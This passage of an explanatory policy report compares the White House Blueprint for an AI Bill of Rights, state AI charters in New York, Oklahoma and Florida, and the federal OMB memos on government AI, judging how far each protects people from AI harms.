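# AI Bills of Rights and Similar State Charters: Whether They Protect People from AI Harms

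## What an AI bill of rights is and how to judge one

An AI bill of rights is a document or statute that lists the rights people have in relation to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Typical entries are the right to know when a program is answering and the right to have a person reconsider a program's decision. The White House published the best-known example, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. Legislators in New York, Oklahoma, Florida and other states have since tried to write their own lists into law. In this report, "charter" means any of these documents, whatever its legal standing.

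The name is a little misleading because it suggests the Bill of Rights in the United States Constitution, which binds the government and which courts enforce. Several AI bills of rights are only proposals in a legislature, and the most famous one is not even a proposed law. So the first thing to find out about a charter is its legal form.

### Four legal forms

The Blueprint is guidance, meaning advice from a public body that nobody has to follow. It is a 73-page white paper in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out five principles for automated systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17* (2023), in which legislative staff explained the Blueprint to lawmakers, notes that it does not provide specific policies to implement or prescribe the text of any statute.

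A legislative resolution records what lawmakers think or intend. SCR 17, the resolution covered by that staff analysis, affirms the principles of the Blueprint and commits the California Legislature to examining and implementing them in its later work. It places no obligation on companies or agencies. The state Senate approved it 33–0 and the Assembly by unanimous voice vote, and it needed no signature from the governor, according to Contra Costa News' *Legislature Adopts Sen. Dodd's Groundbreaking AI Resolution* (2023). The official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), reached the Secretary of State on 23 August 2023. The committee staff disclosed that ChatGPT had generated the wording in January.

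Even a bill with strict duties and heavy fines has no legal force until both chambers pass it and it survives any veto by the governor. Most state charters never became law.

A statute is a bill that has become law, but it does not necessarily bind companies, as Connecticut's 2023 act shows. Governor Ned Lamont signed it that June, and Route Fifty reported the signing under the headline *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023). The act required an inventory of the state's own AI systems, assessments of their impact, and a working group. The group had 21 members, and one of its tasks was to recommend whether Connecticut should adopt an AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. The act itself did not adopt one. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy Act* (2023), an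 entry in a catalogue of AI laws, classes the act as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

### Who owes what to whom

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that scores job applications, and the program gives a low score to a woman who applied to be a cashier. The firm that built the program is the developer. The supermarket is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people. An Oklahoma bill on LegiPlex (2025) similarly defines a deployer as any public entity, private organisation or individual that "implements AI systems for operational use".

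The distinction matters because a charter can cover one of the two and leave out the other. New York's bill A3265, as published by the New York State Senate, is inconsistent about whom it covers. Its rights apply against persons "developing" automated systems, while several of its duties fall on designers, developers and deployers together. Its penalty falls on an "operator", a term that is not among the bill's fourteen definitions. The supermarket is probably the operator, but the rights apply against the software firm, and a court would have to resolve the mismatch.

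A declaratory right is one that a law states without giving anyone a duty to respect it or setting a penalty for violating it. An example would be a state law that gives every job applicant the right to fair treatment by automated systems and provides nothing more. Southwest Ledger's *Proposed Oklahoma Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bill of Rights* lists several such rights. For example, citizens are entitled to know when they are dealing with an AI engine instead of a real person, and when an AI engine wrote a contract they rely on, but the entries do not specify who must inform them.

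An operative duty specifies who must do what and the consequence of not doing it, so the people it binds know how to comply. One example would be "An employer must tell each applicant beforehand that a program will score the application, and pays $500 for each applicant it does not tell."

The remaining question is who can sue the supermarket. If the law gives the woman a private right of action, she can sue over the violation herself. Otherwise, she can complain to the state's attorney general and rely on that office to act. New York's bill expressly rules out suits by the person harmed. It sets a penalty of at least three times the damage caused, which the attorney general can recover for the people of the state.

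When the Florida Senate voted on a charter in April 2026, the only senator to oppose it was Erin Grall, a Republican. She objected that its words "do not match up with actual rights" that people would have when harm came. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that she thought the bill did more harm than good if it led parents to believe the state had protected their children when it had not. Whether she was right about that bill depends on its text, but her worry applies to any charter, since a reassuring list of rights might make people less careful.

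### What became of the main charters

Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 89–0 on 14 March 2024 to pass HB 3453, a bill "establishing the rights of Oklahomans when interacting with artificial intelligence". A House committee had already approved it 10–0. On 27 March the state Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it died, according to LegiScan's *OK HB3453* (2024).

A second Oklahoma charter, SB 2085, followed in February 2026. Its official summary closely resembles the title of Florida's charter, covering a list of residents' rights, limits on government contracts with certain suppliers, and rules for companion chatbots, which are designed to hold a continuing, personal, human-like relationship with the user. BillTrack50's *OK SB2085* (2026) shows the bill entering committee on 3 February, with no later step. LegiList's *SB 2085* (2026) lists the committee as TECHTEL.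 Representative Cody Maynard, a co-author of HB 3453, saw three narrower AI bills pass the House that year and stall in the Senate. He told the public radio station HPPR that explaining the need for them had taken "a lot of education" (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

Florida may have come closest to passing an AI bill of rights. FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* ranked SB 482, the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, as the most significant AI proposal of the 2026 session. The Florida Senate's official history, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025), shows that the bill was filed on 22 December 2025. Two committees approved it 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March 2026. The House received it the next day but never took it up. It "died in messages" on 13 March, meaning it expired among the papers the Senate had sent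 to the House. An identical House bill died in a subcommittee the same day.

Governor Ron DeSantis then put the charter on the agenda of a special session. Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026) reported that on the morning of 28 April the House speaker, Daniel Perez, who preferred to leave AI rules to the federal government, said the House would not consider it. The Senate convened at noon that day, passed the refiled bill, SB 2-D, by 37 votes to 1, dealt with a companion bill on public records, and adjourned at 12:25, according to the Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026). The bill's history page, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), shows that it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

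The table lists these by date, along with the California and Connecticut measures. Legislators first introduced New York's charter as A8129 in the Assembly and S8209 in the Senate, then reintroduced it as A3265 after neither became law. *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list by the law firm Steptoe that is current to 3 August 2026, is a useful source for checking on A3265 and on the country as a whole.

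| Date | Charter or related measure | Form | What became of it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (White House) | Guidance | Published; non-binding | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| June 2023 | Connecticut AI act | Statute | In law; ordered a study of a possible charter | AGORA |
| August 2023 | California SCR 17 | Resolution | Adopted; endorses the Blueprint | California Legislature |
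| 2023–24 session; refiled for 2025–26 | New York A8129/S8209, then A3265 | Bill | First pair did not become law; A3265 absent from the list of enacted laws in August 2026 | Steptoe |
| March 2024 | Oklahoma HB 3453 | Bill | Passed House 89–0; died in Senate committee | LegiScan |
| February 2026 | Oklahoma SB 2085 | Bill | Sent to Senate committee; no later step on record | BillTrack50 |
| March 2026 | Florida SB 482 | Bill | Passed Senate 35–2 on 4 March; died in House on 13 March | Florida Senate |
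| April 2026 | Florida SB 2-D | Bill | Passed Senate 37–1 on 28 April; died in House on 29 April | Florida Senate |

The three floor votes in Oklahoma and Florida totalled 161 in favour and 3 against (many Florida senators voted twice), but they produced no law. A lopsided vote in one chamber appears to be poor evidence that a charter will pass. It may even indicate that legislators risk little by voting for it.

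No state appears to have enacted an AI bill of rights under that name. Steptoe's list of enacted laws contains none, and its heading for civil liberties and consumer protection is empty. But the list is incomplete. It omits Colorado's rewritten AI law and Georgia's chatbot law, both signed in May according to LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs. The list is therefore some evidence that no state has enacted such a charter, but not proof.

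Florida may try again, because its legislature has new leaders. Sam Garrison, the new House speaker, opened the term on 17 November 2026 by urging members to act on AI. Until then, the House had deferred to the federal government for two years, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026). Garrison also announced a committee on advanced technology and digital security, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, voted for SB 2-D in April but says his priority is the cost of living. The House Democratic leader, Christine Hunschofsky, filed a comparable bill last session.

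All this makes a revival easier than it was under Perez. But The Miami Focal reported a new committee and no new bill. The danger Garrison described was AI that improves itself until humans can no longer control it, whereas SB 482 dealt with parental consent, disclosure, personal data and the use of people's likenesses. A speaker could take that danger very seriously and still see no reason to revive the bill.

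### Six questions

A charter is an effective safeguard if people suffer less harm from AI, or get a better remedy for it, than they would have without the charter. This takes more than passing the law. It requires favorable answers to six questions, which follow a natural order.

1. Coverage: does the charter reach the harm in question? The Blueprint is about systems that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. By the California committee staff's reading, a chatbot that helps a doctor with a diagnosis falls inside that scope and the same chatbot helping with a homework essay falls outside it.

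2. Duty: must somebody in particular do something? California's resolution fails here, since it obliges only the Legislature that adopted it.

3. Enforcement: will anyone act when the duty goes unmet, and will it cost the offender enough to matter? A law that relies wholly on an attorney general is only as good as that office's budget and interest.

4. Legal survival: does the law stay in force? A court may strike it down, Congress may displace it (lawyers call this preemption), or the state may think better of it. Colorado passed a sweeping AI law in 2024, and on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement. CBS News (2026) quoted the sponsor's verdict on the original: "It was pretty aggressive."

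5. Compliance: do companies and agencies do what the law demands? The supermarket might post its notice where no applicant looks, or decide that its program falls outside the definition.

6. Benefit: are people better off when companies comply? Florida's charter would have had companion chatbots remind users every hour that they are not human. A company could send every reminder on time, and a lonely teenager could go on exactly as before. Only a study of users could settle whether the reminders help.

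A binding charter has to pass all six stages, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. For example, triple damages do not help a person whose harm the charter leaves out. If a charter had an 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, its chance of passing all six would be about 26 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is made up, and the stages are surely not independent (a vague duty, for example, is also hard to enforce). Still, a charter that looks fairly promising at each stage is less likely to pass all six than to pass any one of them.

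Guidance is a partial exception because it creates no duty, so there is nothing to enforce and nothing for a court to strike down. An organisation may still follow it voluntarily, or a government may write it into its software contracts. Guidance should therefore be judged mainly on coverage, compliance and benefit. It would be a mistake to dismiss the Blueprint merely because it is non-binding, or to credit it with every good practice that came after it.

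The text of an unenacted bill is enough to judge its coverage and duties, and to some extent its enforcement, but not its effect on behaviour. Florida's charter never took effect, so no employer has complied with it or evaded it. Evidence about what organisations do, and whether people benefit, has to come from guidance and from enacted laws with similar duties, such as chatbot laws or laws that require bias audits (tests of whether a system selects or scores some demographic groups less favourably than others).

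Evidence from enacted laws is best applied one duty at a time. Experience with a chatbot law helps in judging the chatbot provisions of a Florida-style charter, but it is little help in judging New York's A3265, which would require independent evaluations of all automated systems within its scope and let residents read the results. Colorado's new law is also little help with A3265, because its drafters dropped many features of the 2024 act in favour of disclosure, as LexBlog reported while the bill was pending.

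The laws that pass may well be the ones that companies find cheap to obey, in which case good compliance with them would overstate how well companies would comply with a more demanding charter. Conversely, employers who ignore a weakly enforced law might still obey one with serious penalties. Many of the laws are also new. Those signed in May 2026 had existed for about seven months by early December. That left little time for companies to change their products and even less for anyone to measure whether users were safer.

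## What the federal Blueprint said and what it changed

In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced that the country "should clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect", as the privacy group EPIC recalled in *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). The office published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, after a year of public meetings and written comments. In *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), the CHRO Association, an employers' group, saw the word "blueprint" as a step back from what the White House had first called for.

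Few of the Blueprint's ideas were new. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace them to 2014, when civil rights groups published principles for the use of big data and researchers held a first meeting on fairness in machine learning. A 2019 review examined 84 statements of AI principles, and more than half included transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. The Blueprint's five principles roughly match that list. The Blueprint went further than most by adding a long technical companion that describes how an organisation could follow each principle. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the government memo that grew out of it, so she has a stake in how influential the Blueprint appears.

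### The five principles

In its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy addresses the reader as "you" and attaches practices to each principle. Here is one practice for each:

- Safe and effective systems: before using a system, an organisation should test it in conditions close to real use and compare it with the people who do the job now. Their performance is the minimum it has to meet.
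- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: the organisation should test for disparities between demographic groups, both before launch and afterwards. It should also guard against proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race.
- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data that its specific purpose strictly requires.
- Notice and explanation: people should learn that a system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it produced a result that affects them. This holds even when the program's output was only one factor.
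- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and deal with a person instead. They should also be able to reach someone who can quickly correct an error.

Under the Blueprint, the supermarket whose program gave the woman's application a low score would have compared the program with its own recruiters and checked whether the program scored women lower. She would know that a program had scored her, learn why the score was low, and be able to ask a person to look again. These measures would give her a good deal of protection if the supermarket provided them.

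Some of these practices are easier to check than others. An auditor could compare a program's error rate with a recruiter's. An opt-out "where appropriate" is harder to check, because the supermarket can decide that one is not appropriate.

### The scope test and the exceptions

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that have a meaningful effect on rights, opportunities or access. It defines "automated" very broadly, covering "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to make or aid decisions but excluding background infrastructure such as web hosting. A landlord's spreadsheet that ranks tenants would count, even without machine learning. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that technical definitions become outdated quickly and that simpler tools can do the same harm.

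According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint "does not constitute U.S. government policy", does not bind even federal agencies, and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States in court. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), released the same day, described the principles more warmly, as "core protections to which everyone in America should be entitled". This is consistent with the disclaimer only because "should" expresses a goal rather than an existing legal right.

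The disclaimer qualifies the principles most heavily for the police and the security services. The principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. Police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. For national security and defence, the Blueprint defers to existing policies, such as the Defense Department's AI principles.

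This is awkward because several of the Blueprint's examples of harm come from policing. In one, an algorithm kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it was based on past arrests. In another, facial recognition contributed to wrongful arrests. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the principles but said "there should be no loopholes or carve-outs", according to The Nexus of Privacy's round-up of reactions, *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*.

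Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that officials expected federal departments, rather than the Blueprint itself, to provide enforcement sector by sector. The health department would watch AI in healthcare, and the housing department would investigate discrimination in housing. In practice, the Blueprint led most clearly to binding rules on the government's own use of AI.

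### From advice to orders

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to the executive branch. It told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' operations and spending, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order named the Blueprint and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as sources for those practices.

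OMB issued the resulting memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst compared it with the Blueprint and found the same three groups of covered interests in nearly the same words: civil rights and liberties, equal opportunities, and access to critical services. Some sentences about testing are identical. NIST's framework, by contrast, lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so an organisation with a high tolerance could follow it and do very little. The memo takes the Blueprint's approach of specifying in advance which effects on people require protection.

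The Blueprint mostly influenced the memo's contents and was not the reason OMB wrote it. Congress had already ordered OMB in a 2020 statute to write guidance on government use of AI, and it repeated the order in 2022. OMB also published a draft only two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, so staff must have started earlier.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt its minimum practices for covered AI or stop using that AI. Every covered system needed an impact assessment, a realistic test, a review by someone outside the development team, and continued monitoring. For "rights-impacting" AI, agencies also had to look for significant gaps in performance between demographic groups, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review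 and an opt-out where practicable. According to the legal research service DataGuidance, the White House gave the example that travellers could refuse facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration.

Agencies could delay or avoid these duties in several ways. An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Its own chief AI officer could waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Intelligence agencies were exempt. The duties also applied to a system only if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision, a narrower test than the Blueprint's, so a score that an official weighed alongside many other factors might not be covered.

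Most of the privacy principle was also left out. Friedler and Selbst suggest, from anecdotal evidence, that this was because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify internally.

### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This did not cancel the memo, which was also based on the two statutes. In a second order that month, Trump told OMB to revise the memo within 60 days. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. By then, agencies had been required to follow the old minimum practices for only four months.

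*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) merges the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". It gives agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices and requires them to discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The table compares the main practices across the three documents.

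| Practice | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Advised | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Advised | Required | Required |
| Monitor after launch | Advised | Required | Required, where feasible |
| Train the people who operate the system | Advised | Required | Required |
| Look for gaps between demographic groups | Advised | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate test; agencies monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law |
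| Seek the public's views | Advised | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Required, where appropriate |
| Human review or appeal | Advised | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required, when appropriate |
| Tell people about an AI decision against them | Advised | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Opt out in favour of a person | Advised, where appropriate | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |

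The practices that survived best are internal to the agency, such as testing and training, while the two that disappeared are ones an affected person would notice. Dropping them also weakens the right to appeal, which the memo keeps. Someone who does not know that AI contributed to the loss of a benefit has less reason to ask for a human review and may not know what to challenge.

Protection against discrimination narrowed too. The 2024 memo told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal. The 2025 memo refers only to unlawful discrimination, and Friedler and Selbst found that it no longer contains the words "equity" or "bias". They admit that some cuts may be tidying, since the new memo is about a third shorter. But the same administration rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. Algorithms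 usually discriminate this way, so the change probably matters.

The binding memos were, however, stricter with federal police than the non-binding Blueprint had been. Both treat many federal law-enforcement uses of AI as covered unless an agency determines otherwise, and the 2025 list includes crime forecasting, facial recognition and social media monitoring. Intelligence agencies remain exempt, and M-25-21 also excludes national security systems. Neither memo covers local police departments, and OMB's 2024 memo did not even require agencies to make the practices a condition of federal grants.

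The M-25-21 memo appears to govern agencies now, and its deadline for the minimum practices passed on 3 April 2026. Limited pilots are exempt, and chief AI officers can still grant waivers. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a veteran whose claim was rejected with the help of an AI system cannot sue under it and has to rely on the agency's appeals process or on other law. The memo also does not address state charters, unlike the separate 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

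### How agencies responded

Federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and the 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000 uses. That year agencies also had to describe the risks of their more sensitive systems, and those descriptions give some evidence of how seriously they took M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst examined two departments of similar size in the inventory.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses, of which 145 affected rights or safety. It missed the original deadline for almost all of those 145, but had extensions. The assessments it did complete were thorough. In one, for a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, the department wrote that clinicians might rely too heavily on the score, that the model could steer care unfairly if it was biased, and that the model's performance was getting worse and an update was under way.

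The Department of Justice reported 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use whose risks it had to assess. These systems included ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, and some that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Yet a study the department had funded raised problems with ShotSpotter, and NIST tests had documented bias in facial recognition.

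Ranking agencies by missed deadlines would put Justice far above Veterans Affairs, which seems backwards, because the extensions at least let the public know that work remained. An entry of "None" makes the matter look settled, and nothing in Friedler and Selbst's account suggests that anyone sent the forms back.

This is thin evidence about agencies as a whole, because it covers what two departments wrote in one year rather than how their systems performed. The inventory was also due after the 2024 election, when officials could guess that the rules might soon change. The comparison doesn't show what M-24-10 caused, either. An order from Trump's first term had required inventories since 2020, and Veterans Affairs may have been monitoring its suicide model anyway. But the comparison does show that the same binding instruction can lead to a serious assessment in one department and an empty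 form in another.

Replacing the earlier memo with M-25-21 gave the slower agencies more time. A system with an extension in late 2024 would have had until late 2025 at most to comply. Under M-25-21's new timetable, the same system could have run without the full set of practices until April 2026, sixteen months after the first deadline. Veterans Affairs had well over a hundred systems with extensions.

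### How companies kept their promises

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out, and the White House turned much of its attention to the companies building the most powerful models. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary commitments from seven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the Blueprint. They include testing models for dangerous abilities and helping people recognise AI-generated images and audio, but not giving job applicants an explanation or an appeal. They are still a useful test of whether companies keep their promises to a government when there is no penalty for breaking them.

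*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each of the 16 companies got a point for every indicator where the paper found enough evidence in material the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

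The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model. The average score for it was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

The study measures what companies disclosed, so these figures do not show that companies kept about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores could be too low as a measure of conduct, for several reasons. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose it. Some of the signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' own accounts.

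Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as carefully without signing. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, and earlier signatories also tended to score higher. Membership and early signing may have encouraged good practice, or companies already inclined towards good practice may have been the first to sign. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no data from before the commitments.

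The firmest finding in the study by Wang and colleagues is that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments or to tell the public what the companies had done. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, fit the business of the company that makes them, and require public evidence. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. Such reports would take little effort and would have settled many of the uncertainties in their study.

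### Did the Blueprint shape law or stand in for it?

The Blueprint supports the argument, made by defenders of non-binding charters, that such documents work slowly by giving later lawmakers something to copy. Within eighteen months, sentences from it were in a memo that bound most of the federal government. The influence reached companies too, since OMB's rules on buying AI require contracts for high-impact uses to comply with the minimum practices. Some of it also outlasted Biden's presidency. The definition of high-impact AI still covers civil rights, education, housing, credit, employment and critical government services, much as the Blueprint did. Friedler and Selbst consider this continuity more striking than the changes, and MeriTalk, a trade publication that had no part in writing either document, also reported that the new memo closely follows the Biden-era guidance.

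It is less clear how much of this came from the Blueprint. Accuracy, regular monitoring and accountability were already among the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order, and Congress had told OMB to draw on them, so they would probably have survived without the Blueprint. The Blueprint had more influence on the individual notices and opt-outs, which the new administration removed, so its remedies have lasted less well than its list of protected interests.

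Outside the federal government, the Blueprint's influence is easy to find but has little force so far. California's resolution and New York's bill both draw on it, and the bill copies its five principles, but neither gives the supermarket applicant an explanation of her score.

Critics make the opposite charge, that a charter like this lets institutions look responsible without giving anything up. That criticism fits the voluntary commitments better than the Blueprint. A company could announce that it had signed the commitments and get good publicity without showing that it had done anything. The Blueprint had no signatories, so companies had less to publicize. Any undeserved credit would have gone mainly to the White House, which could announce a "bill of rights" without getting one through Congress.

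The Justice Department answered "None" instead of describing its risks, even though a binding memo had made the practices mandatory. This is the most troubling example of responsibility that exists only on paper. The critics are right that words are easy to write, but mandatory paperwork is also easy to fill out if nobody reads it.

A more serious version of their worry is that a mild charter reduces the pressure on lawmakers to pass a strict one. The Blueprint acknowledges that some of its protections would require new laws. Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in September 2024, would have given several of the principles legal force, especially the one on discrimination. It had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Blueprint may have helped such bills by supplying their vocabulary, or hurt them by making it look as though someone was already dealing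 with the problem. Neither Friedler and Selbst's history nor the study of company commitments can show which, because both follow what happened after the White House acted, with no comparison case in which it did not.

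## Which harms the charters cover and which they leave out

State legislators borrowed very different amounts from the Blueprint. New York's charter copies most of it, Oklahoma's keeps mainly the idea of notice, and Florida's mostly covers other subjects. Whether a charter covers a person's complaint about AI therefore depends on the state.

### The three lists beside the Blueprint

The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025), the text of A3265, has one section for each of the Blueprint's five principles. It leaves out the Blueprint's exceptions for police and intelligence work, so on paper it protects people better in those areas. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covers unjustified differences in a system's effects as well as unequal treatment. The protected groups include people with an arrest record and victims of domestic violence.

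Most of the eight entitlements in Oklahoma's HB 3453 are to information, though the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Committee Passes Numerous AI Regulation Bills* (2024) describes all of them that way. One of the others lets people opt out of having their data used in an AI model. The list also appears to include a right not to face discriminatory bias and a right to approve AI-made media that recreate one's voice or image.

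The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the committee's version of the bill, lists twelve rights, and the text the Senate passed in March kept them all. The first two are a right to use AI to improve one's own life and a parent's right to supervise and limit a child's use of it. Two more are rights to know whether one is talking to a machine and whether AI helped make a political advertisement. One covers personal and biometric data. Four deal with crime, altered sexual images, defamation and the commercial use of a person's likeness. The last three are about AI that imitates copyrighted characters or living people without consent.

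The table includes protections from elsewhere in the Florida bill as well as the twelve listed rights.

| Blueprint principle | New York A3265 | Oklahoma HB 3453 | Florida SB 482 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Testing before use, monitoring, independent evaluation | No right to testing before use | No right to testing before use |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Tests for disparities, safeguards against proxies | Apparently a general right against discriminatory bias | None |
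| Data privacy | Collect only necessary data; respect people's choices about its use and transfer | Opt out of data use in AI models | Know about data collection; no sale of identifiable data |
| Notice and explanation | Notice, and an explanation of how and why | Know when AI is answering or wrote a contract; no explanation of decisions | Know when AI is answering or helped make a political advertisement; no explanation of decisions |
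| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Opt out where appropriate; human review of errors and appeals | None | None in general; parents can opt a child out of AI teaching tools |
| Outside the five principles | Little | Watermarks; apparently approval of media using one's voice or image | Parental control; a right to use AI; likeness, crime, defamation and copyrighted characters |

The protections missing from Florida's charter mostly concern decisions about people. The Blueprint addresses cases where an employer, a lender or an agency uses a program to judge someone, and it calls for a tested program, an explanation and somebody to appeal to. Florida's charter addresses cases such as a child talking with a machine or a stranger using AI to steal an identity. It lists two rights about copyrighted characters and none about automated decisions on jobs, loans or benefits.

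Parental control also differs from the rights in the Blueprint because it belongs to the parent rather than the child using the system. It could protect a twelve-year-old who doesn't understand what a chatbot is doing, but it could also expose a seventeen-year-old who confides in one about trouble at home.

### Why the sponsors chose these rights

According to the New York bill's findings, this generation is the first able to build machines that make decisions only people could make before, so residents affected by those machines need "meaningful oversight". The findings also include a warning against overburdening developers or driving them abroad, but the bill's duties are no lighter for small firms than for large ones.

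Jeff Boatman, the Republican who wrote Oklahoma's bill, explained it by saying that "transparency is paramount". Transparency helps people who can act on what they learn, such as a customer who finds out that a program wrote her contract and can ask a lawyer to read it. It may come too late to help a job applicant whom a program has already rejected.

The technology trade association CCIA (2024) opposed Boatman's bill partly because the bill's broad definition of AI would cover harmless uses, such as a backing track in a recording or a sports prediction. It wanted disclosure to depend on risk instead. It also warned against relying on watermarks, which identify a file's origin, because a fraudster could add one to a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

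The warning about watermarks is strong. The argument about risk is fair for sports predictions, but CCIA also wanted to limit liability to cases that cause harm or pose a risk. People often need notice to find out whether a system has harmed them.

Senator Tom Leek, who sponsored Florida's bill, said it was "predominantly about protecting Florida's children and vulnerable adults, as well as consumers", as Orlando Weekly reported. WUSF (2026) reported that he expected the Senate to be dealing with AI, particularly companion chatbots, for many years. Governor DeSantis claimed more broadly that the bill defended "consumers, medical patients, and families", according to The Capitolist. The bill has no provision specifically for patients, though a patient talking to a clinic's chatbot would get the bill's reminders that no human was answering.

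Neither statement explains why the bill omits discrimination. The Trump administration had already rejected the idea that a practice can be discriminatory through its effects alone, and Florida's Republican sponsors may have agreed, but that is a guess. The bill's subjects do overlap with the president's. His December 2025 order on state AI laws asked for a federal framework that would protect children and respect copyrights, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). A charter focused on those subjects was presumably easier to defend to fellow Republicans than one focused on equity assessments.

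It did not win over the House speaker, Daniel Perez, who objected to any state acting first. "This is bigger than just one state," he told reporters, but he added that Florida would have to act if Congress did not, according to the Miami Herald. DeSantis had argued in March against waiting for Washington, saying that "big tech won't let Congress do anything", according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) did attack the contents, calling them "troublingly broad and vague".

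### Five harms

Of the charters, Florida's does the most to protect a teenager whose chatbot encourages her to harm herself, but it doesn't cover the encouragement itself. A minor would need a parent's consent to hold an account on a companion chatbot platform. The parent could read every conversation, set daily limits, and receive a timely alert if the child told the chatbot that she wanted to hurt herself or someone else. The platform would also have to take reasonable measures against "material harmful to minors". But the Senate's bill analysis shows that Florida law defines this phrase to cover only sexual material, so a chatbot that wrote approvingly about suicide would not breach that duty. It would not set off the alert either, because the alert depends on what the child writes.

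California's chatbot law, which the same analysis describes, addresses the problem more directly. It requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. Florida's drafters knew of this law but chose stronger parental controls instead, which would not help an eighteen-year-old. Although Leek mentioned vulnerable adults, the bill gives adults who talk to companion chatbots mainly the hourly reminder and some privacy.

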